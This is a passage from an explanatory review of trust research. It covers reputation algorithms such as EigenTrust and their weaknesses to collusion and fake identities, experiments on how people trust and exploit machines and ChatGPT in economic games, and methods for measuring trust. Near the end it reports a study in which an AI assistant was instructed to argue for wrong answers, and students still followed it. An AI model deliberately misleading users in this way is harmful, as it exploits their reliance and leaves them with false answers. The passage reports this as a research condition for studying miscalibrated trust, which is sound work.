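Each source yields a trust value from −1 to 1 and a reliability from 0 to 1. For sources based on ratings, reliability rises with the number of recent ratings and falls when the ratings disagree. FIRE then averages the trust values, weighting each by its reliability and by the importance the user gives that source. Suppose direct experience gives 0.2 with a reliability of 0.3, references give 0.8 with a reliability of 0.6, and the user considers both equally important. The overall value is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.6.

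A sensible partner shows only its best references, so they overstate its quality, but a newcomer can get them immediately and with almost no effort. Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 providers of varying quality and 500 consumers that tried unknown providers often at first and less often later. Consumers that relied on direct experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then gained less than consumers with references did after five.

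The simulation included only agents that report honestly, so it shows how much genuine references can help. A signature proves who wrote a reference but not that it is true, so a provider could collect false references from friends.

### One score for a whole network

In the models above, each agent can reach its own view of a partner. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead compute one score for each member that everybody uses. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, whose members, called peers, download files from one another and sometimes receive fakes. It works as follows:

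1. Each peer takes the number of good downloads it has had from another peer, subtracts the number of bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these results by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. This stops a peer from inflating its friends' scores with enormous ratings.
3. Each peer's score becomes the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the peer that gave it.
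4. The network repeats step 3 until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

A group of cheats could still trap trust by giving high ratings only to one another. Every round therefore passes a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few peers that the designers know to be honest, such as the network's founders. The new score of peer *i* is

*t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*) × (*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *a* *p*ᵢ,

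where *c*₁ᵢ is the rating that peer 1 gives peer *i*, *t*₁ is peer 1's score from the round before, and *p*ᵢ is peer *i*'s portion of the reserved share, which is zero for ordinary peers. Google's PageRank scores web pages in a similar way, by the links they receive from other well-linked pages.

EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the network, so they only rank peers and don't give the probability that a peer will behave well. A peer with a score of zero may be a cheat or a newcomer. An agent can use the scores to choose between partners, but not to decide whether the best one available is good enough to trust.

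Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers that always supplied fake files and vouched for one another. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random, and about 10% were fake when they used EigenTrust. Most of the remaining fake files came from honest peers, which supplied one by mistake 5% of the time.

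Peers in these simulations chose download sources at random, in proportion to their scores. 10% of the time, they picked a peer with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn a reputation. In a trial with 20 honest peers, always choosing the peer with the highest score sent more and more requests to a single peer, because each successful download raised its score further.

### How cheats get round reputation

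Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

**False reports.** Every defence against false praise needs some evidence that the cheats do not control. Ignoring unusual reports works only if most witnesses are honest. TRAVOS needs later experience to check the reports against. EigenTrust needs its pre-trusted peers, because without them a group of cheats could greatly raise its own scores. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which brokers buy and sell reports, and agents that report falsely gradually lose money.

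Kamvar and colleagues tested a subtler version of this attack, in which some malicious peers supplied only genuine files, then used their good scores to vouch for others that supplied fakes. To spread 5,000 fakes, the malicious peers had to supply about 400 genuine files, compared with more than 1,000 when each one mixed genuine files with fakes. The attack works because EigenTrust is built on the assumption that peers with good files also give honest ratings. TRAVOS should resist it better, since it scores witnesses on their reports.

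**Fresh identities.** In the beta system a newcomer starts at 0.5, so anyone whose estimate has fallen below that gains by rejoining under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some form of authentication prevents this. Another rating system, SPORAS, starts newcomers at the lowest possible score, so nobody gains from a fresh start. Huynh and colleagues point out that this penalises honest newcomers and may discourage them from joining.

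EigenTrust reserves some downloads for newcomers, so an adversary could create thousands of peers, take most of these downloads, and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making it harder to join, for example by asking new users to read distorted text. Software can now read such text, so a deposit or a verified identity would be a better barrier against AI agents.

**Good conduct followed by betrayal.** An agent can build a good reputation and then use it to cheat. In a simulation with 53 honest and 20 malicious peers, the malicious peers did the most damage when half of their files were genuine, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. Forgetting old experience helps an agent react faster when another agent turns dishonest. Giving more weight to valuable deals makes it harder to build a reputation through trivial sales and then use it to commit one large fraud.

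Neither remedy helps much against a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred files. Its record of 99 good files and one bad gives a trust estimate of 0.98. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not handle this case. When one failure would be ruinous, the agent has to check the work or limit what it risks. Knowing why the partner has behaved well so far would also help, but the agent can't learn that from a count of outcomes.

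### Judging a human teammate

An agent that works with people may need to judge their motives as well as their results. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) build on Castelfranchi and Falcone's work by asking what an agent might infer from a person's visible behaviour about that person's hidden qualities. They take those qualities to be ability, benevolence and integrity, as Mayer and colleagues defined them.

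In their experiment, 54 people each spent ten minutes in a simple online supermarket, fetching products for two artificial agents, X and Z. Participants chose which agent to help, and could then bring the product, give up, or falsely claim to have collected it. To create some variety, the researchers let one group see every product from a distance, asked a second to imagine that X was a friend, and asked a third to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score. The rest got no extra instructions. Afterwards, all participants rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity.

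| Quality | What the agent could observe | How it related to people's ratings of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time and moves per product, and speed of movement | Weakly for time and speed (correlations of −0.2 and 0.2), not at all for moves |
| Benevolence | Share of completed tasks that were for X | Modestly (0.3) |
| Integrity | Lies, abandoned tasks, and unequal treatment of X and Z | Unclear, because few people lied or gave up |

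People who rated themselves as more trustworthy overall tended to fulfil a larger share of X's requests, with a correlation of 0.5. The share of X's requests that a person fulfilled had a stronger correlation, 0.8, with the share of that person's completed tasks that were for X, but this is partly because both measures count the tasks completed for X.

The results show why benevolence is difficult to observe. People who imagined X as a friend rated their goodwill towards it about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with no special instructions, but hardly favoured it more in practice. Asked about their goals, 39 participants said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, 25 said they had gone for the nearest ones, and only two said they had set out to help X in particular. A person who helped X may have done so only because its product was closer, and some participants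 did not see the agents as teammates.

A longer experiment might do better, since benevolence towards a particular partner takes time to develop. But an agent would still find it hard to tell whether a person helped out of goodwill or convenience unless it saw them give something up to help. It would also need to know how the person treats others, but an agent often sees only its own dealings with them.

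There is also no independent measure of a person's trustworthiness to check the agent's estimate against. Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2023) propose comparing the results of the agent's decisions with those of agents that always trust, never trust, or choose at random. This is a practical test, although an agent could pass it without being right about anyone's motives.

An agent can also ask people what they are able and willing to do. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, argues that the answers can help the agent allocate tasks more fairly and efficiently. In one study in the dissertation, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their willingness in non-critical work, but put efficiency first when the work was urgent or the stakes were high. Willingness may be all the agent needs to know to assign current tasks, but benevolence and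 integrity matter more for predicting what a person will do once the effort or reward changes.

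## What people do in trust games with humans and machines

Berg and colleagues ran the first trust game experiment, in which first players sent an average of $5.16 of their $10, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). The experimenters tripled the money, so second players had to return a third of what they received for the first players to break even, but they returned less. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes that first players lost money on average in this experiment and in many later ones. Trusting strangers paid off in Dunning and colleagues' game, but there the stranger had to return either half the money or nothing. In the original game, a second player can also return a token amount.

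*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. People sent less when payment was random, when their partner was simulated, and when the experiment took place in Africa. Second players returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the money by a smaller number. Berg and colleagues had used a double-blind procedure, which hides each player's choices from the experimenters as well as from the other players. This procedure made no significant difference across the replications, so a wish to impress the researchers probably does not explain why people send money.

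### Separating trust from other motives

To tell trust apart from generosity or a taste for gambling, experimenters compare the trust game with versions that remove one of these motives.

Economists control for generosity with a dictator game, in which the recipient can't send anything back. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) compared it with the trust game. If people send an average of $5 in the trust game and $2 in the dictator game, about $2 of the $5 is generosity and the other $3 depends on the prospect of getting something back. Drucker and colleagues repeated Cox's study in 2026 and reproduced one of its findings but not another, so it is safer to run the control alongside each new experiment than to rely on an earlier estimate.

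Experimenters control for attitudes to risk by replacing the second player with a random device. Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe an experiment by Houser and colleagues in which people's attitudes to risk predicted how much they gambled on a computer's responses, but not how much they sent to a person. So someone who avoids gambles may still trust strangers.

Experimenters can also ask players to forecast what their partner will do, and pay them for accuracy. Forecasting that nothing would come back shows distrust, so a player who sends nothing despite forecasting a good return must have some other reason. Without the payment, players might give a forecast that makes their own choice look sensible.

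### The price of betrayal

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) used a simple trust game to measure betrayal aversion, the extra dislike people have of losing because someone cheated them rather than by chance.

| Outcome | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player does not trust | $10 | $10 |
| First player trusts, second player honours it | $15 | $15 |
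| First player trusts, second player abuses it | $8 | $22 |

The first player can gain $5 or lose $2 by trusting. A player who makes this choice once and cares only about average winnings should trust if the chance of gaining the $5 is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for their "minimum acceptable probability", the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would trust, rather than simply whether they would trust. They then revealed what share of second players had chosen to honour trust. If this share was at least as high as a first player's answer, that player trusted, and the partner's choice decided the payoffs. Otherwise both players received $10.

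If a player answers 0.40 and the share turns out to be 0.29, she keeps her $10. If she had answered 0.20 instead, she would have had to take a gamble she considered too risky, so she does best by answering honestly. Her expectations about strangers do not matter either, because she states only the odds she needs to accept the gamble.

Two other groups faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome. In one group the first player was alone, and in the other a second person received the payoffs in the table but made no choice. The average minimum acceptable probabilities were 0.37 for players who were alone, 0.32 for those with a passive partner, and 0.54 in the trust game. The passive-partner game and the trust game had the same payoffs for both people, so the gap of 0.22 between them measures aversion to betrayal.

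This gap can be turned into a price. Give the good outcome a value of 1 and the bad outcome, when it comes from the urn, a value of 0. A player who needs a chance of 0.32 to gamble on the urn must value the safe $10 at 0.32. Now suppose betrayal is worse than bad luck by an amount *b*. If the same player needs a chance of 0.54 to trust a person, then

0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × *b* = 0.32,

which gives *b* = 0.22/0.46, or about 0.48. The good and bad outcomes are $7 apart, so if value rises in proportion to money, being cheated feels like losing about $3.35 more than the $2 actually lost. This player would refuse to trust even if half of all strangers were honest, although trusting would then earn $11.50 on average.

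Only 31 pairs played this trust game. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran the same design in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey and added the American data, for a total of 833 people. The average gap was 0.15. It was largest in Oman (0.25) and the United States (0.22), and was not statistically significant in Brazil (0.08) or China (0.09). Later evidence on the effect is mixed, so its size is uncertain.

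Betrayal aversion should make people more willing to trust a machine than a person, if they do not think a machine can betray them. But people may expect a machine to return less than a person would, or may not care whether it profits. Experiments can therefore find either more or less trust in machines than in people, depending on what participants know about the machine.

### When ChatGPT makes the partner's decision

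The largest of these experiments found less trust in machines. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games online, and asked another 647 to judge which decisions came from ChatGPT. Both players in each pair were people and received the payoffs, but ChatGPT could make a decision in place of one of them.

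Players read about ChatGPT and saw examples of its output in unrelated tasks. They knew it would be acting for another participant. In most versions of the experiment, they made one choice for when the partner decided personally and another for when ChatGPT decided. They got no feedback between games.

In the trust game, the first player could send 2 units, which became 6, and the second player could return any part of the 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, each player chose whether to cooperate. In the coordination game, two players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 10 units, and if the other rejected the offer, neither got anything.

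| Decision | Human partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

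All of these differences are statistically significant, but most are small. Asking for the two choices side by side may have encouraged people to treat the partners differently.

People had good reason to send ChatGPT less in the trust game, because it returned little, even though it often sent money itself. But they were wrong to hold back in the Stag Hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated and anyone who did not cooperate with it earned 5 units instead of 8.

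The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. ChatGPT always cooperated here too, but a player who defected against it earned 8 units instead of 5, while the person it was acting for got 1 instead of 5. Players may have defected because they expected ChatGPT to defect, or because they were happy to profit at its expense. Their answers afterwards give some support to both explanations. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the AI's trustworthiness and cooperativeness at 2.08 and people's at 2.25. They also said they cared less about equality when the AI was deciding, even though a person would receive the money.

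Dvorak and colleagues also tailored ChatGPT to the person it acted for. Participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT made decisions as someone with those preferences. Players thought this made its decisions somewhat more representative of the other person, but they treated ChatGPT no better.

### Optional and hidden use

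In some versions, participants could choose whether to delegate to ChatGPT. They delegated 38% of decisions when the partner could respond to the delegation, and 41% when the delegation stayed hidden. They delegated the decision whether to trust more than half the time, but the Stag Hunt decision only about a quarter of the time. These rates may overstate people's confidence in ChatGPT, because participants who delegated did not have to write a justification.

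People were about as generous towards a partner who had chosen to delegate the decision to ChatGPT as towards one whose decision ChatGPT had taken over at random, so choosing to delegate drew no extra punishment.

When delegation was hidden, players made one choice without knowing whether their partner or ChatGPT would decide. They behaved much as they did towards a known human, even though they expected others to delegate. So the loss of cooperation came from knowing, rather than just suspecting, that ChatGPT was deciding.

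Hidden use of ChatGPT was also hard to detect. When the independent judges saw a human decision and an AI decision, they told them apart better than chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated. They did better in four of the five games when they could also read a justification, because ChatGPT's were more technical.

Requiring disclosure when an AI is deciding lets people protect themselves from an AI that returns little, but it also makes them cooperate less with one that would have cooperated. Dvorak and colleagues suggest combining disclosure with independent testing of AI systems, which would give people better grounds for trusting the reliable ones.

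ChatGPT's choices came from a version released in January 2023, so they are weak evidence of how current models would play. People's reactions may also have changed, although those who had used ChatGPT before the experiment reacted no more favourably than those who had not.

### Experiments that found more trust in machines

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025), participants played a trust game with either a human or a machine that honoured trust with the same probability as humans did. Participants trusted the machine more. Facial-expression software also detected more anger when they were deciding whether to trust a human.

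Delle Foglie and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the difference in trust. Participants held similar beliefs about how both kinds of partner would behave, and were equally comfortable with not knowing the exact odds. The difference remained after controlling for these beliefs and attitudes, as betrayal aversion predicts. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, likewise describe trust in the two as economically similar but emotionally different.

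*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) studied how trust develops. Each of its 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some labelled AI. A program actually controlled every partner, returning money 25%, 50% or 75% of the time depending on the partner. Participants invested equally often in both kinds of partner at first, but more often in those labelled AI as the game went on. After a loss, they were less likely to stop investing if the partner was labelled AI.

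To explain this, Tan and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the choices. In models of this kind, a player keeps an estimate of what a partner is worth and adjusts it after each round:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate).

If the estimate is 0.6 and the partner keeps the money, which counts as 0, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the estimate to 0.42, while a rate of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.54. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for good and bad results. Participants had a lower rate for bad results when the partner was an AI, but the same rate for good results with human and AI partners. Their starting estimates did not differ significantly either.

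Tan and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is more resilient than trust in humans, but it was also less well calibrated. Participants withdrew faster from supposedly human partners who returned money less often, but how often an AI returned money had no significant effect on how their investment changed over time. According to the model, participants also chose more randomly with AI partners, so they may have kept investing partly to see what would happen.

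### Who receives the machine's share

Experiments with machines also differ in what happens to the money the machine earns. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not tell participants where this money went. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people to see whether it mattered.

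Some participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for themselves. Others made the same choices after their partner had chosen to let them decide, so they could repay a kind or unkind move. The table shows how often people chose the division that was worse for themselves.

| Partner, and who receives the partner's money | Earlier studies that told participants this | Generous choices |
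|---|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | Not applicable | 30% |
| Machine, an uninvolved person receives it | 7 | 24% |
| Machine, its programmer receives it | 2 | 24% |
| Machine, which keeps it | 14 | 13% |
| Machine, nobody receives it | 5 | 9% |
| Machine, no information given | 132 | 14% |

People playing with a machine were much more generous when a human would benefit, although less generous than when they played with a human directly. When they were ahead, they would give up about 53 pence to give a human partner another £1, about 31 pence if the pound went to a person through a machine, and almost nothing if no person gained. They also stopped repaying kind and unkind moves when no person gained.

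Participants who received no information acted as though the machine kept the money. When asked, 42% of them said nobody would get it. In a separate group who read the same instructions but did not play, only 18% gave that answer. Von Schenk and colleagues infer that players chose to believe this because it excused their selfishness.

These results help explain why people returned less money to ChatGPT and made it lower offers in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, which also put a machine between two people. They suggest that many earlier experiments exaggerated how badly people treat machines, because a simulated partner often earns nothing for anyone, while outside the laboratory a company or a user usually benefits. This may be one reason Johnson and Mislin found that people send less to simulated partners.

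The experiments probably disagree about trust because participants expected different things from the machines. Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to guess how ChatGPT would play and thought it somewhat less trustworthy than a human. Delle Foglie and colleagues' machine matched human behaviour, and participants expected the same from both, so their dislike of being betrayed could have led them to favour the machine. The destination of the money does not explain the disagreement. Dvorak and colleagues' participants knew that a person would receive ChatGPT's earnings, which should have made them more willing to send money, yet they trusted it less than a human.

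### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

The first player in a trust game can refuse to take a risk but cannot exploit the partner. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a person may defect against a machine either to avoid a risk or to exploit the machine, and an experimenter can't tell which without knowing what the person expected the machine to do.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which people played Prisoner's Dilemmas against either another person or an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. They recorded the players' beliefs as well as their choices. In single games, players cooperated equally often with both kinds of partner. When they played a fixed number of rounds with the same partner, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person.

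Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues define exploitation as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. People who expected cooperation were more likely to defect against an agent than against a human. At least some of the lower cooperation with machines therefore comes from exploitation rather than distrust. A questionnaire about trust would miss this problem, and making the agent more reliable might worsen it.

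This result could be reconciled with Tan and colleagues' finding that people are more forgiving of an AI if people take their dealings with machines less personally. They would then mind less when a machine lets them down and feel less guilt about letting it down. This explanation fits von Schenk and colleagues' finding that participants neither rewarded nor punished machines when no person stood to gain.

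An agent that responds to how people treat it may do better than one that always cooperates. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemma games with language-model agents that could communicate and had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. The paper reports that language-model agents can overcome people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. Judging by its title, the agents that did so were imperfectly fair.

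In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with no fixed last round. The 126 participants, who could chat with it either before every round or only before the first round with each new partner, cooperated with it at a high rate. Besides using a newer model, the experiment favoured cooperation because players could talk and did not know when the game would end. The data on human partners come from an earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants could also affect the comparison.

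### Making the chatbot more humanlike

Companies often give assistants names and friendly manners, and critics worry that this makes people trust them too much. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested this with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human. People mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied; hardly anyone mentioned consciousness or a soul.

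In the main experiment, each participant chatted for four or five minutes with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied two things:

- **Design.** The more humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
- **Sociability.** The more sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and tasks.

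Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, starting with 100 points worth real money. They learned that nobody knew how the chatbot would decide what to return, and that it aimed to maximise its own points.

Participants rated the version that was humanlike in both respects about 0.4 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to it as to the least humanlike version, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations.

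A result can fail to reach statistical significance because the study was too small, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They chose 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest difference that would matter, and the data ruled out a difference that large in either direction for every comparison between versions. If the standard deviation of the amounts sent were 30 points, for example, this would rule out an average change of 6 points or more. A separate Bayesian analysis found that the data were at least 12 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

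This is strong evidence that a humanlike manner did not raise trust overall in this game. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because participants did not see the humanlike versions as more competent. That would make sense for advice, but returning money takes no skill, so the instructions may be a better explanation. Participants had just learned that the chatbot was playing to earn points for itself, and a friendly conversation about food gave them no reason to think otherwise. People who ask a chatbot for medical or financial advice get no such warning, so a humanlike manner could affect them more.

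The average also hides some differences between countries, which are in what people said about their trust rather than in the points they sent. In Brazil, people who met more humanlike versions said they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but little warmth lowered reported trust, and people were less inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more within a country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat the national results as exploratory.

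## Measuring a person's trust by questionnaire, behaviour and body signals

People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour, as it did among the Brazilians in the chatbot experiment. Researchers who study people working with machines also need measures that suit a cockpit or an office, where a trust game is impractical. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 30 measures based on questionnaires, behaviour, or bodily signals such as heart rate.

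Researchers most often measure trust with questions they wrote themselves, often just one, such as how much the participant trusts the system. This is quick, but it makes results hard to compare across studies, and usually nobody has tested whether the questions measure trust.

### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three researchers used a statistical method to group words related to trust in machines. This produced one cluster for trust and another for distrust, and they drew 12 statements from the two clusters. Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7.

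A later questionnaire, in *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition*, combines and refines items from earlier scales and sorts them by the kind of trust they concern. One item under "human-like trust" is "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being." Its factor loading, which shows how closely answers to an item follow the dimension it belongs to, is 0.87 out of a usual maximum of 1. Other items concern whether the technology is competent. Someone who thinks machines cannot care about anyone may score low on the human-like trust items and still depend on AI every day. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, another scale that Kohn and colleagues describe, lets respondents skip questions they think do not apply to a machine.

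### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the Jian scale on 1,485 people and found an alpha of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. These are high values, but a scale can get a high alpha because its items repeat each other. For example, one of the trust items describes the system as "dependable" and another describes it as "reliable".

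To test validity, Scharowski and colleagues showed each participant a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot, for example, answered that the sky is brown. Whether the system worked or failed accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores. The scale can therefore detect a large difference in performance, but this was an easy test. A user at work is more likely to face a system that is usually right and occasionally wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

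The scale's best-known fault is that Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust scores and average all 12 items. Suppose one user rates every trust and distrust item 6, because she finds the system impressive but is suspicious of its purpose. Her combined score is 4.3. A lukewarm user who averages 4 on the trust items and 3.2 on the distrust items also gets 4.3, although the two users might behave quite differently.

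Scharowski and colleagues found that a model treating trust and distrust as a single dimension failed all three of their main tests of fit, while a model with separate dimensions passed two. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more tended to distrust it less, but each score explained only about half the variation in the other.

It is less certain that distrust is a separate state of mind, because people sometimes answer negatively worded questions differently whatever the subject. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, which used a six-item trust scale in a national survey in China, found that answers to two items meant to measure perceived competence, one positive and one about wariness, barely agreed. Respondents may have misread the reversed item, or they may have seen a machine's competence as a reason to be wary. Reporting trust and distrust separately at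 least preserves the difference between these answers.

McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions, though they used a single score for their main analysis. In their first study, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. With trust scores added, a statistical model explained 77% of the variation in people's intention to use the car, up from 35%, and 88% for the medical app, up from 64%. This is good evidence that the scale predicts intentions. The study does not show that the scale predicts behaviour, because participants had only read about the system and reported their trust and their intentions one after the other.

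Some questionnaires also mix attitudes with intentions, although Lee and See's definition of trust separates the two. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses a scale that covers both and calls the result "subjective trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports identical figures but calls the same scale a measure of "subjective reliance". A reader who compared only the labels would think the results were about different things.

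Scores on even a well-designed questionnaire depend on how well people understand the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limitations in the manual, but tended to forget those they never met on the road. Their stable scores reflected the situations they had experienced, and gave little indication of whether they would trust the system too much in a new one.

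Answering 12 questions during a task interrupts it, and answering them afterwards relies on memory. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version for repeated use, and it predicted intentions in much the same way as the full scale. Kohn and colleagues describe an even quicker method, in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

### What people do with advice

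Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone, but each measure has other possible causes besides trust.

| Measure | Sign of more trust | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Following a recommendation or responding to an alarm | The person would have done the same anyway |
| Delegation | Handing over a task the person could do | The task is tedious |
| Switching | Replacing one's own answer with the machine's | The person was only guessing |
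| Verification | Checking the machine's work less often | Checking takes too long |
| Decision time | Accepting advice faster | The person is in a hurry |

Switching is more informative than agreement. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and then sees an AI system's answers, which match hers on 70. She switches to the system's answer on 12 of the other 30, so her switch rate is 40%, but her final answers match the system's 82% of the time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate to test whether the trust people report after one problem predicts what they do on the next.

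When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose someone values a house at £300,000, an AI system suggests £400,000, and she settles on £330,000. She has moved £30,000 of the £100,000 towards the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1. If the advice matches her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

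A person can give a system's advice a weight below 1 without distrusting it. If her errors and the system's are independent and typically the same size, the best weight on average is 0.5, which means moving halfway to the system's answer. If the system's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8. Her weight of 0.3 is too low in both cases, but a researcher would have to measure her accuracy and the system's to know that.

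These measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this design, and 20 had novices as participants. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an assistant because they do not have an answer yet.

### Following advice without trusting it

Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may accept a machine's output because they have no attention to spare. An operator watching several screens may let an automatic controller run even if she doubts it, and start checking it again when the shift gets quiet. Some operators also check more when they are bored. If an experimenter introduces a better system and a heavier workload at the same time, a rise in compliance could come from either.

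People may also rely on a machine because they lack a good alternative. Lee and Moray's research on automation suggests that operators rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Someone who barely trusts a translation program will still use it if she cannot read the language. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the workload constant, offering a realistic way to do the task without the machine, and asking people how confident they are in their own ability. Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires for the same reason.

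*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of self-confidence. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, students could change their answer before learning which was correct. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

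| Assistant's record on the first four questions | How likely students said they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, out of 7 | Students who adopted its answer to the fifth question |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Most students took the third assistant's advice even though they recognised that it was unreliable. There were only two options, so anyone who expected it to be wrong again should have chosen the option it did not recommend. But the fifth question was one the student had been least sure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In another experiment, the last question was one that students had answered confidently, and only 21% adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been wrong. Students also earned nothing for correct answers,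 so they may have been less careful than with a real decision.

The ratings and the behaviour also showed different parts of what students had learned about the assistants. Ratings clearly separated the assistant that was always wrong from the one that was right half the time, but how often students adopted their answers did not differ significantly. Ratings hardly distinguished the two better assistants, but students' confidence moved significantly further towards the one that was always right.

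Neither measure showed whether students understood why the assistant was wrong. Those who used the worst assistant gave similar scores to the possibility that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and to the correct explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). They noticed a problem but could not tell whether the assistant lacked ability or integrity, two of Mayer and colleagues' three qualities.

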